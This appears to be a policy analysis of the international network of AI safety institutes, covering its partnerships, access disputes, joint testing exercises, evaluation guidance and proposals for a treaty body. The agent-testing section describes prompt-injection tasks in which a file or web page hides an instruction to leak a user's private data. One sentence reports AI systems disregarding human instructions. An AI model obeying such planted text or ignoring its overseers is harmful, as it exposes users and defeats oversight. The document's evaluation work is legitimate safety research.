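The first five rows are pairs of network members, out of 45 possible pairs, although governments may have made other agreements. The United States belongs to two of the five pairs and Britain to three. If the United States were the hub of a pure hub-and-spokes structure, it would belong to every pair.

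If the United States withdrew, three of the five ties would remain, but they would form two groups, with Britain, Canada and France in one and the EU and Japan in the other. Only France's membership of the EU and the institute network would connect the two groups.

Counting ties in this way treats them all as equally valuable. No other country can replace the United States for access to unreleased models, but Britain is at least as central for testing methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Britain's Inspect software and that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes.

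### The institute network as an organisation

Raimondo launched the institute network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement, said cooperation "may include" coordinating research and developing evaluations together, among other things, but did not assign anyone a task. The ten initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the last of them, Kenya, in September, though it had not signed the statement. Germany and Italy had signed it, but they take part only through the EU.

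The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it was better seen as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. They proposed giving votes to countries with established institutes and lesser rights to others. They also proposed a small secretariat with permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the American and British ones, and rotating places for the rest.

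At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and adopted a lighter form of leadership, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the coordinator's job as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement and does not mention any authority over the other members.

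The new name also marked a narrower purpose. The UK government attributed the change to the pace of AI development and the members' long-term priorities. The change probably also suited the American administration, since governments can agree on measurement even when they disagree about how much safety to demand.

The network cannot bind its members. Its guidance is voluntary, so an institute that ignores it breaks no rule.

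The network also cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. UK AISI, its coordinator, has no such power, and the members that do have legal power over developers have not transferred it to the network. In September, UK AISI lost access at the request of another member's government, and there is no sign that the network helped restore it.

The network cannot certify a model as safe. Its members would first have to agree on a pass mark and on who decides whether a model has reached it. Adan and colleagues advised them to keep the question of acceptable risk out of the network's work entirely, because the answer depends more on values than on evidence.

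### American interests in a common forum

In February 2026, when the network published its first points of consensus on automated evaluations, CAISI said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). It also aims to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and approaches based on first-rate measurement science.

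CAISI has had some success in shaping the network's guidance. NIST noted that the preliminary consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, including a draft on automated testing that it had recently released for comment. UK AISI acknowledged in July that the network's first full guidance builds most notably on a NIST publication. This doesn't make the guidance biased, because NIST has long experience of measurement and other institutes can check for themselves whether a rule about logs or scoring works. National interests can more easily influence the choice of which dangers to test for.

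Even before the second Trump administration, in 2024, CSIS urged the United States to lead the international network of AI safety institutes because the network's practices would mostly affect American companies. The EU's AI Act required the AI Office to produce codes of practice telling developers of the largest models how to assess and report serious risks. CSIS thought the office might draw on the network's work. If it did, American officials in the network could influence European rules before they applied to American companies.

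The institute network complicates Cha's view that a hub loses influence in a joint forum. The network makes no decisions that bind the United States, so the other nine members cannot outvote the United States on anything important. American officials can also put a proposal to all nine at once instead of to each separately. A hub has little reason to avoid a forum like this and may well prefer it to separate talks.

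The same officials could object strongly if the network began holding votes or gained the power to certify models, so American support for the present forum is weak evidence that the United States would support a stronger one.

### Whether separate partners would quarrel less

One argument for separate agreements is that partners who have little to do with one another have little to fight about. The East Asian record supports this only weakly, because Japan and South Korea quarrelled despite their separate treaties. The institutes have no comparable history of conquest, but they could still clash over early access, secrets, regulation and what counts as harm. Separate agreements would prevent such a clash only if direct ties between the institutes caused it.

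#### Early access to a model

A developer preparing a release has just a few weeks and is only somewhat willing to let outsiders handle the model. If it will admit only one foreign institute and two want to test the model, they compete for access even if they have an agreement with each other.

Separate bargaining may make the rivalry worse, because each institute has a reason to offer the developer easier terms than the other, such as a shorter test or a promise to publish less. With an agreement, they could take turns, or one could examine cyberattack and the other biological misuse, and then they could share the findings. Adan and colleagues note that shared results would keep institutes informed even if only some of them had models to test.

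UK AISI's early access to Claude Mythos Preview gave other foreign institutes reason to envy it, but the conflict that became public in 2026 was between Britain and the United States, over which of them should test first. The 2024 memorandum did not cause or prevent this dispute. A structure without ties among the partners would not have prevented it either, because the dispute was between a partner and the hub.

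#### Passing on a partner's secrets

Direct ties between institutes can create conflict. For example, CAISI might tell UK AISI in confidence how it got a model to reveal a hidden ability, and UK AISI might pass this on to a third institute. If the method leaks, CAISI will blame UK AISI, which may blame the third institute. This route to conflict would not exist without the tie between UK AISI and the third institute.

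The danger grows with the number of institutes that hold the secret. If each has an independent chance *p* of leaking it, the chance that at least one of *k* institutes does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With a hypothetical *p* of 2 per cent, the risk is 2 per cent with one institute, about 6 per cent with three and about 18 per cent with ten.

Adan and colleagues give two further reasons for caution. Companies may be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they expect the institutes to share results with one another, and governments may refuse to share findings about cyberattacks with the whole network because these concern national security. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might share methods for cyberattack tests only where their countries already exchange intelligence and have secure facilities, while the full network works on less sensitive matters.

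Governments have also restricted sharing. The American–British memorandum makes it subject to contracts, and Britain and Canada chose Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. In a contribution to the network's July meeting, the Canadian institute argued for disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details, such as cyber datasets and ways round a model's safeguards. These restrictions do not guarantee secrecy, but they address the problem by limiting what the institutes share. Ending cooperation would also stop the exchange of scoring rules and software, which carries little risk.

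An agreement between institutes can make the rules for sharing information clearer. An institute that has promised in writing not to pass on a third party's information without permission knows that it needs permission even when another institute asks informally.

#### Voluntary testing and binding law

Testing before release is mostly voluntary in the United States and Britain, while the EU places legal duties on the developers of the largest models. These differences come from domestic politics and would exist even if the institutes had no agreements with each other.

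In September 2026, Canada was one of 20 countries that called for stronger oversight of AI during the UN General Assembly, while the United States rejected any push for regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). A developer could one day face conflicting demands, for instance if European law required it to hand over information about a model that American officials had asked it not to share. Separate agreements with the United States would not remove that conflict or give the two sides a shared forum for discussing it.

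The direct ties have at least kept technical work going. The EU and the United States were both listed as members when the network completed its guidance in July, even though the EU was regulating companies that the United States wanted to leave largely alone. They could work together because the guidance covers how to run a test, and each government still decides whether to require testing.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute stressed that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, although it hoped to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards. An American official could still see this as preparation for regulation, especially as Narayan was announcing stricter rules on AI-related security breaches at about the same time.

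The governments' positions can also move closer for reasons unrelated to the institutes. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. That brought the American position closer to Britain's, at least on this subject.

#### What counts as harm

Governments may disagree about which harms to test for. A government with different priorities from UK AISI's might care more about how chatbots affect children or how models behave in the country's own languages. When Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was asked in September about the country's role in AI safety, he pointed to proposed rules on chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

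A common forum makes differences in the institutes' priorities more visible, because its members have to agree on a text. Partners with separate agreements can each write down their own priorities and never compare them. The disagreement appears later, when one institute relies on another's report and discovers that nobody tested for the harm it was concerned about.

The network has mostly avoided the issue by concentrating on measurement. This has prevented conflict, and institutes can usefully agree on how to define an incident or report a result. But it leaves each government to make the most contentious judgement, which is how much danger is too much. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could be an impartial mediator because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Its dependence on American models limits that role, since it would find it hard to rule against the government that can interrupt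 its access.

Of the four conflicts, only the one over secrets depends on direct ties between the partners, and they can reduce it by restricting what they share. The other three can arise between governments whose institutes have no contact. The claim that keeping institutes separate prevents conflict is therefore weak for AI testing, although the record is short and governments tend not to publicize disputes over intelligence.

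### Whether doubt about the United States brings its partners together

Under Izumikawa's negative connection, partners should instead draw closer to one another when they begin to doubt the hub. America's partners had good reason for doubt in 2026, after the June directive against foreign nationals and the September request.

The timing of the British–Canadian renewal fits the prediction. The renewal came 19 days after Politico reported the September request, and the two governments described it as a deepening of their earlier partnership. Canada was also looking for other partners. Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, and four days later he discussed an international AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

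But several of these contacts began before the request became public. The Dominican Republic Post's *UK and Canada discuss AI risks and defence ties* (2026) reported talks between the two countries on 16 September, eight days before Politico's story. Canada's alliance with Germany was also in place by then. Politico's story therefore cannot have started the process. General doubt about the United States still could have, because the June directive was three months old and Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI.

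The renewal has other possible explanations. The Canadian Press described global alarm in the preceding weeks over AI systems that had disregarded human instructions. Burnham's plans for the G20 also gave Britain a reason to look for allies on AI safety. When the two governments announced the renewal, they linked it to the risks of rapidly advancing models and did not mention the American request. They might have left out the request even if it had prompted the renewal, since access had reportedly returned only two days earlier.

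Some evidence counts against the negative connection. In the spring of 2024, when American cooperation seemed secure, the United States signed its memorandum with Britain, Britain and Canada formed their partnership a month later, and the institute network followed. Ties with the hub and ties among the partners grew together, partly because the institutes were new and all looking for partners, so this does not disprove the connection. It does show that a partner can have a strong tie to the United States and still want others.

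Britain's response to losing access also does not fit the model. It first asked Washington to restore the old arrangement. In July, only weeks after the directive against foreigners, UK AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment of a Chinese AI model, and the United States was still a member of the network when it met that month. On 12 October, the day before the renewal with Canada, UK AISI named the American centre as a technical authority it had worked with in partnership. Solomon's talks with the G7 were not clearly a turn away from Washington either, since the United States is a member.

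The partners' ties may complement American access more than they replace it. Let *m* be the number of unreleased models that UK AISI can test in a year and *g* what Canadian help adds to each test. Let *f* be the value of everything in the partnership that does not depend on access, such as shared work on open models or a stronger position in talks with Washington. The partnership is then worth

*gm* + *f*.

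Suppose *m* is 10, *g* is 0.5 and *f* is 2, so that the partnership is worth 7. If Britain lost all access, the first term would fall to zero, and the partnership would become more attractive than before only if *f* rose above 7. If Britain missed one model, the first term would fall by 0.5, and a rise in *f* of more than 0.5 would outweigh the loss. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a brief scare could strengthen the partnership while a permanent loss of access could weaken it, because each partner would have less to offer the other.

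Izumikawa could trace Taiwan's interest in a regional pact through diplomatic records, but for Britain and Canada there are so far only dates and public statements. Earlier drafts of the renewal would help show whether the September request changed its terms. If American access remained secure and the two institutes still carried out the staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations they have agreed to explore, that would also be informative, because the negative connection gives them little reason to make the effort.

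## Whether different institutes' test results can be compared

In their agreements, institutes mostly promise to exchange methods and findings. A finding from London is useful in Ottawa or Tokyo only if testers there would have reached much the same result with the same model. Members of the institute network examined whether they would in three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. These exercises are the best public record of why two institutes' results differ and how much institutes have to agree on before one can use another's result, although the models tested and their scores are long out of date.

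### The layers of an evaluation standard

Institutes can share some parts of a standard but not others. The table breaks a standard into seven layers, using UK AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as the example.

| Layer | What the testers decide | In the test of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Which danger to look for | Breaking into a reasonably well-defended company network |
| Tasks | What the model has to do | Solve Zero Energy, a simulated network with no planted weak route |
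| Software | How the tasks reach the model and its actions take effect | A configuration error gave the model more internal access than the testers intended |
| Effort | How hard to push the model, through prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget | 12 attempts with the cyber safeguards off |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and who judges it | A run either solved the range or did not |
| Threshold | Which score counts as dangerous | OpenAI's "Critical" tier |
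| Reporting | What to publish, in how much detail and when | A public account two weeks after release |

Differences in the upper layers carry through to the lower ones. Suppose two governments both regard a model as dangerous if it solves half of a set of tasks, but one country's institute allows ten times as much computing power in its test. The same model may then count as dangerous in one country and acceptable in the other. Disagreement about the threshold is less of a problem, because each government can apply its own threshold to a shared score.

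### One model, three scores

In the November 2024 pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | Mathematics, first score | Mathematics, after joint debugging | Reading comprehension | Prompt for reading comprehension |
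|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The mathematics test, GSM8K, consists of word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight problems. Yet the model seemed to get one problem in ten wrong in Singapore's first run, and only about one in 28 in the American run.

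Most of the extra errors came from the testing program, not the model. A correct solution counts as wrong if the program looks for the final answer in the wrong place or cuts the reasoning off too early. After Singapore fixed this, the gap between its score and the American one shrank from 6.5 points to 0.2.

The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. The institutes gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points for the two scores. If those are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points, so the gap is about twice what chance would typically produce. The British testers had used different worked examples, which may explain the gap.

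The reading test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the text cannot answer, to see whether the model invents something. Its score combines precision *P*, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answer that the model gives:

2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The American testers had spent extra time improving their prompt for this test, while the other two teams had kept to basic instructions, and the American score came out 9.4 points above the British one. If governments had set a threshold at 80, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones. None of the teams made a mistake, and both the American and British scores are useful. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, which matters if a determined attacker might use it, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get.

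The institutes could therefore resolve the difference in mathematics by debugging, but resolving the difference in reading comprehension required deciding what the test was for. Their remedy was to report a range of scores under different prompts.

The American institute also ran a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers supplied the worked reasoning in English for all fourteen languages. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

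### Human reviewers and automated judges

Many safety tests have no single correct answer that a program can check, so someone has to read what the model wrote and decide whether it was harmful. With thousands of answers to read, testers often leave this to another language model, known as an automated judge. In the second exercise, in February 2025, the members compared such a judge with human reviewers.

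Singapore and Japan led the main strand, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes started with 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get round a model's instructions. They translated most of them into nine other languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute gave these to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and speakers of each language then reviewed them.

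The reviewers found 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average and 74 per cent of the other's, with somewhat lower rates outside English. The automated judge's ratings differed from the reviewers' on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was highest for Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, followed by Telugu at 15.0 and Mandarin at 10.6. Most often, the ratings differed because the model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the automated judge rated the answer acceptable on the basis of the warning.

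A breakdown by the Japanese institute suggests that the judge is less reliable than these figures imply. In one set of 400 answers in Japanese from the first model, reviewers rejected 81, and the judge rejected only 41 of those. For the second model, it rejected 11 of the 30 that reviewers had rejected. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported that 10 per cent of the first model's answers were unacceptable, compared with the reviewers' 20 per cent, and a second institute using the same judge would have confirmed the lower figure.

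The reviewers were not perfectly reliable either. They could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, and if this swayed them, their real disagreement with the judge was larger. They also applied different standards. When the models gave similar answers in English and French about how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, the English reviewer thought the answer too vague to act on and the French reviewer did not. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so differences between reviewers could account for up to a fifth.

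Translation could change the task. In one prompt the English text asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. Differences in law could also change what a prompt tested. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, and it found that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A request that the designers had meant as a test of piracy was therefore lawful there. Better software cannot remove this kind of difference, because it concerns what counts as harm.

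Britain led a separate strand of testing on cyberattacks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a French test. It repeated everything ten times. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used one program, Inspect, to run the tests and read the records, and they spent less time reconciling interpretations than they had in November.

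### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest. Nine members took part, all except the United States. They tested models as agents with access to software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report on it in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's private data to a stranger. The tools only simulated these actions. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, and reviewers labelled the results again.

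The judges did worse than in February. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. When an agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question, reviewers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. Seah and colleagues think agents are harder to judge than conversations, which is plausible. Some of the increase in disagreement may also come from a better procedure, since Singapore now kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main sheet.

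The results in Farsi show how the same score can mean different things. The weaker agent's pass rate on leaks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers doubt that it was more careful in Farsi. It often failed to operate tools that contained Farsi text, so it could not carry out the hidden instructions even when it tried. The reviewers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. An institute that received only the pass rate would have concluded that the agent was safer in Farsi.

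Britain led the strand on cyberattack, which aimed to find out which settings matter. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking puzzles. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that these three members ran the tests. They first checked that their set-ups matched, with ten attempts at each task and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Then they changed one setting at a time.

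The choice of test affected the success rate most. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference. Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens barely helped, and the two models were already improving little before they reached 1 million.

That last finding was soon out of date. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and in July AISI reported that a higher token limit changes both the measured ability of agents and how fast frontier models appear to improve. If the network had set a standard limit of 2.5 million tokens in 2025, its members' scores a year later would have been comparable but too low.

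The testers also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their detailed results, Seah and colleagues report that one model, labelled E, solved fewer tasks at higher temperatures, while the other, F, was unaffected. In their summary of key findings, they reverse the two models. The detailed results are probably right, because they include an explanation for F's result, which is that other settings limited its randomness. An institute that took its settings from the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

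### Which institutes ran the models

Joint testing can mean that several institutes run a test, or that one runs it and the others read the output. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record a role for each member in each exercise, 29 in all, including who designed the tests and who ran the models.

Every institute that led an exercise, or a strand of one, also ran models in it. Singapore and Britain did both in all three exercises. Australia ran its own tests in the two later ones, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's role grew from reviewing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them within its own framework.

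Reviewers who receive another institute's output can correct the scoring, but they cannot tell whether the software passed the tasks on properly or whether the budget was too small. The February results for ten languages came from Singapore's runs, so ten teams of reviewers could agree about the answers and all miss a fault in how Singapore obtained them. Only Japan and Australia could have noticed one, because they ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves.

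Adan and colleagues also point out that the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They suggest that the instruments worked worst for the languages of participants with the least control over them. Some of the evidence does not fit this pattern. Singapore, which led that strand, was itself responsible for Hindi. In February the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan had co-led the exercise, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5 per cent disagreement. Adan and colleagues accept that the records cannot show that the division of control caused the failures. Their stronger argument is that the people best placed to spot an error in Kiswahili could not rerun the test.

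Coding roles from documents has other limits, most of which Adan and colleagues state. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 roles are unknown. Reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of others, and they may omit some runs. The documents cannot show whether Canada ran no models because it lacked the means or because it agreed to specialise in languages. The coding is also incomplete in places. Adan and colleagues credit Canada's institute with the February sections on Cantonese and Farsi, but Vij and colleagues add the one on Telugu. This makes Canada's contribution larger but does not change the finding that it ran no models.

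### What the network agreed in 2026

The members turned some of these lessons into common principles in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it
- report enough for others to repeat it
- estimate a model's performance realistically, whether at its best or in ordinary use
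- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each test separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are
- consider different languages and cultures

Ten governments could agree on these partly because hardly anyone would object to them. The members were more divided on whether a test should start from a theory of how harm would occur, what to do first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system and not just the model. They left these questions open.

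*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes into more detail. Its most useful passage distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how testers score them. Testers should always score by the same criteria, but they may use different prompts and settings for different models if the aim is to find the best each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Under this rule, the American and British reading scores of 2024 would both have been legitimate, provided that each institute had said which question it was answering.

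The guidance also limits how far testers may tune their prompts. They should divide the questions into separate groups, use a handful to explore and about 70 to 80 per cent to improve the prompt, and report results only on the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. Otherwise they may fit the prompt to the questions they report on. For automated judges, the network advises checking a representative sample against human reviewers and considering several judges, which the Japanese results of 2025 support.

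| Layer | What the 2026 texts cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Define the purpose and the ability to measure in advance | Which dangers to test for |
| Tasks | How to choose an existing test | Which test to use, and how to build a new one |
| Software | Labelled versions, interchangeable parts, use of an established program | Which program |
| Effort | Separate questions for tuning, a record of every setting | The size of the budget |
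| Scoring | The same criteria throughout, automated judges checked against people | The criteria themselves |
| Threshold | Nothing | Everything |
| Reporting | Settings, uncertainty, separate accounts of each test | A common template, and what to withhold |

Agreement is thus firmest on how to run a test carefully and record it. Two institutes could follow all the guidance and still test for different dangers, with different tasks and budgets. They could at least see from each other's records how their tests differed.

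The guidance is also limited to existing automated tests, mainly of a model's abilities. It leaves out agents, safeguards, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Of the four techniques that the British institute described in 2024, it clearly covers only automated question sets. Zero Energy falls outside the guidance both because it tests agents and because the institute had to build it. The network says many of the same practices apply to agents, and UK AISI expects the members to turn to agents next. For now, the members have agreed least in writing about the tests that most affected releases in 2026.

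### Written rules and shared software

An opinion article published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that governments could develop competing standards and companies could face overlapping tests. Institutes can counter this by agreeing on a text, as the network did, or by using the same tools.

The pilot shows the weakness of written instructions. "Eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning" would have passed as a precise instruction, and all three institutes followed it, yet their first scores ranged from 89.9 to 96.4. A written rule would have had to specify how to find the answer in the output, where to cut off the reasoning, and many other details that matter only when they go wrong. A program already contains these decisions, so institutes that run the same version make the same choices without having to think of them.

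UK AISI's Inspect is the most widely shared tool of this kind. It passes tasks to a model, lets the model use tools, handles errors and keeps a record that other users can read. The members' experience in February 2025 is evidence for Inspect, but weaker evidence than they suggest. They adopted it and agreed on their prompts at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the time saved came from the software.

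A shared program also doesn't settle the larger choices. Two institutes could both run the reading test in Inspect, one with basic instructions and the other with an elaborate prompt, and get results as far apart as those of Britain and the United States in 2024. They would also still have to choose which danger to test for and where to set the threshold. Institutes don't all use the same program, either. Singapore ran its parts of the exercises on its own platform, Moonshot, and the network's guidance recommends both Inspect and Moonshot.

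Shared software can give the country that develops it an easily overlooked influence over other countries' tests. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. Users of Inspect likewise adopt British defaults that no government negotiated. The risk is smaller than with access to models because anyone can read the code. If British policy changed, other institutes could also keep using and improving their own copies. Errors in the code are a more likely problem, and a maintainer can correct them without waiting for ten governments to agree.

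Unlike shared code, written texts can explain why a choice matters, so that an institute that uses different software can make the same choice. Regulators can also use them to interpret their own rules, such as the requirement in the EU's code of practice that evaluations be valid and reproducible. Shared code is better for running and recording tests, but a test's purpose and what to disclose about it have to be put in writing. Institutes need both for scoring, because a program can apply a rule consistently only after people have agreed what the rule is.

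### When everyone runs the same test

If every institute runs the same test, they will all miss the same things. The third exercise contains a small example. In one Intercode puzzle, the instructions told the agent to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this mistake directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agents had to download a file that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's.

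If three institutes had run the same puzzles, they would have met the same obstacles and reported similarly low scores, which would have seemed to confirm each other. Members discovered the faults by reading transcripts, not by comparing scores. In the pilot, however, comparing scores revealed a problem, because each institute had written its own code and only one had made that mistake.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the chance that a fault in the shared part of a test hides a dangerous ability from everyone, and *s* the chance that an institute misses it through a fault of its own. The chance that all of *k* institutes miss it is

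*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*^*k*.

Suppose both *r* and *s* are 10 per cent. One institute then misses the ability 19 per cent of the time, and three all miss it about 10 per cent of the time. Adding seven more hardly helps, because the figure cannot fall below *r*. Now suppose the institutes write different tasks, which cuts *r* to 2 per cent, but each has less time to check its own work, which doubles *s* to 20 per cent. Three institutes would then all miss the ability less than 3 per cent of the time. In this invented example, the different tests are better as a group even though each is worse on its own.

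Using several institutes makes false alarms more likely. If each of three institutes has a 5 per cent chance of raising one, the chance of at least one is about 14 per cent, and someone has to investigate it. More importantly, differences between institutes reveal errors only when their results are comparable. Singapore's 89.9 stood out because two other institutes had given the same model the same problems. If each had chosen a different mathematics test, everyone would have attributed the gap to the difficulty of the questions, and the fault might have gone unnoticed.

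A sensible compromise would be for every institute to run a small common set of tasks alongside a larger set of its own. If two institutes get different results on the common tasks, they know the cause is the software, the effort or the scoring. If their results agree there but differ on their own tasks, they have probably learned something about the model. This would also limit the damage from a leak, because training on the common questions would not raise a developer's score on the rest. For this reason, the network's guidance recommends varying the questions and keeping some of them private.

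Uniformity can also narrow what institutes look for. The network warns in its guidance that automating a test creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. A new institute that starts with the only kind of test covered by international guidance may never try the others. The members with the least influence over the common tests may also know of dangers that the rest have overlooked. Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks that referred to M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that many Kenyans use. These became part of a test that other institutes could use, and Singapore's translators replaced M-Pesa with an Indian equivalent for the Hindi version.

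## Proposals for a single international testing body

After the joint testing exercises, each institute could still ignore the others' results, and nobody had to act on a bad score. Researchers have designed international bodies that would change this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a conditional treaty, which would stop work on a model only if tests showed unacceptable risk.

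| Question | Belfield's agency | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | National institutes, while the agency sets standards and inspects | National institutes or other public bodies |
| With what access? | Structured access, perhaps including the weights | A partial or full view of the model's inner workings |
| What follows a bad result? | A national regulator can hold back the release, and a state that does not enforce the standards loses its supply of advanced chips | States have to pause the model's development |
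| Is China a member? | Probably not | Yes, along with the United States |
| Who pays, and who votes? | Not specified | Not specified |

In both designs, the rule, the checks that states follow it, and the penalty would be international, but no single international staff would do all the testing.

### From the institute network to an agency

Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases out of work that governments have already begun:

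1. National institutes evaluate new frontier models, which he expected to happen during 2025.
2. They develop their network, with secure ways to share data and findings.
3. Governments use the international AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and safeguards.
4. The agency starts to check compliance, at first by comparing what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings.
5. It tries out inspections of data centres.

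By late 2026 the institutes had completed the first phase and part of the second. They had made little progress on the third because the network's guidance leaves out thresholds.

The agency's inspectors would see much less than the national testers. Belfield suggests that the inspectors examine randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest data centres, to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. This limited access would protect trade secrets, a concern that led American drug companies to lobby against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s.

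The penalty comes from a second agreement, under which countries that produce advanced AI chips would stop large exports to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards. Chips become outdated so quickly that a state could not rely on a stockpile. The penalty might work against a country that imports its chips, but it would be hard to use against the United States, which hosts most frontier developers and is a main supplier. The other suppliers Belfield lists are Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all close American partners.

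Belfield also assumed that a new generation of models would arrive every one to two years, which would keep the burden of monitoring light. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra that November.

### A treaty that can pause development

Scholefield and colleagues propose that, above a certain amount of training computation, a developer could continue developing a model only while the institutes were satisfied that the risk was acceptable. The institutes would evaluate the model at intervals during development and could ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below agreed levels. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used.

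Earlier proposals set the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. Belfield puts the training run of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so even the highest of these thresholds would have covered it. The lowest is 20,000 times smaller than that run and would cover many harmless models. Scholefield and colleagues leave the figure to the institutes, which could revise it without renegotiating the treaty.

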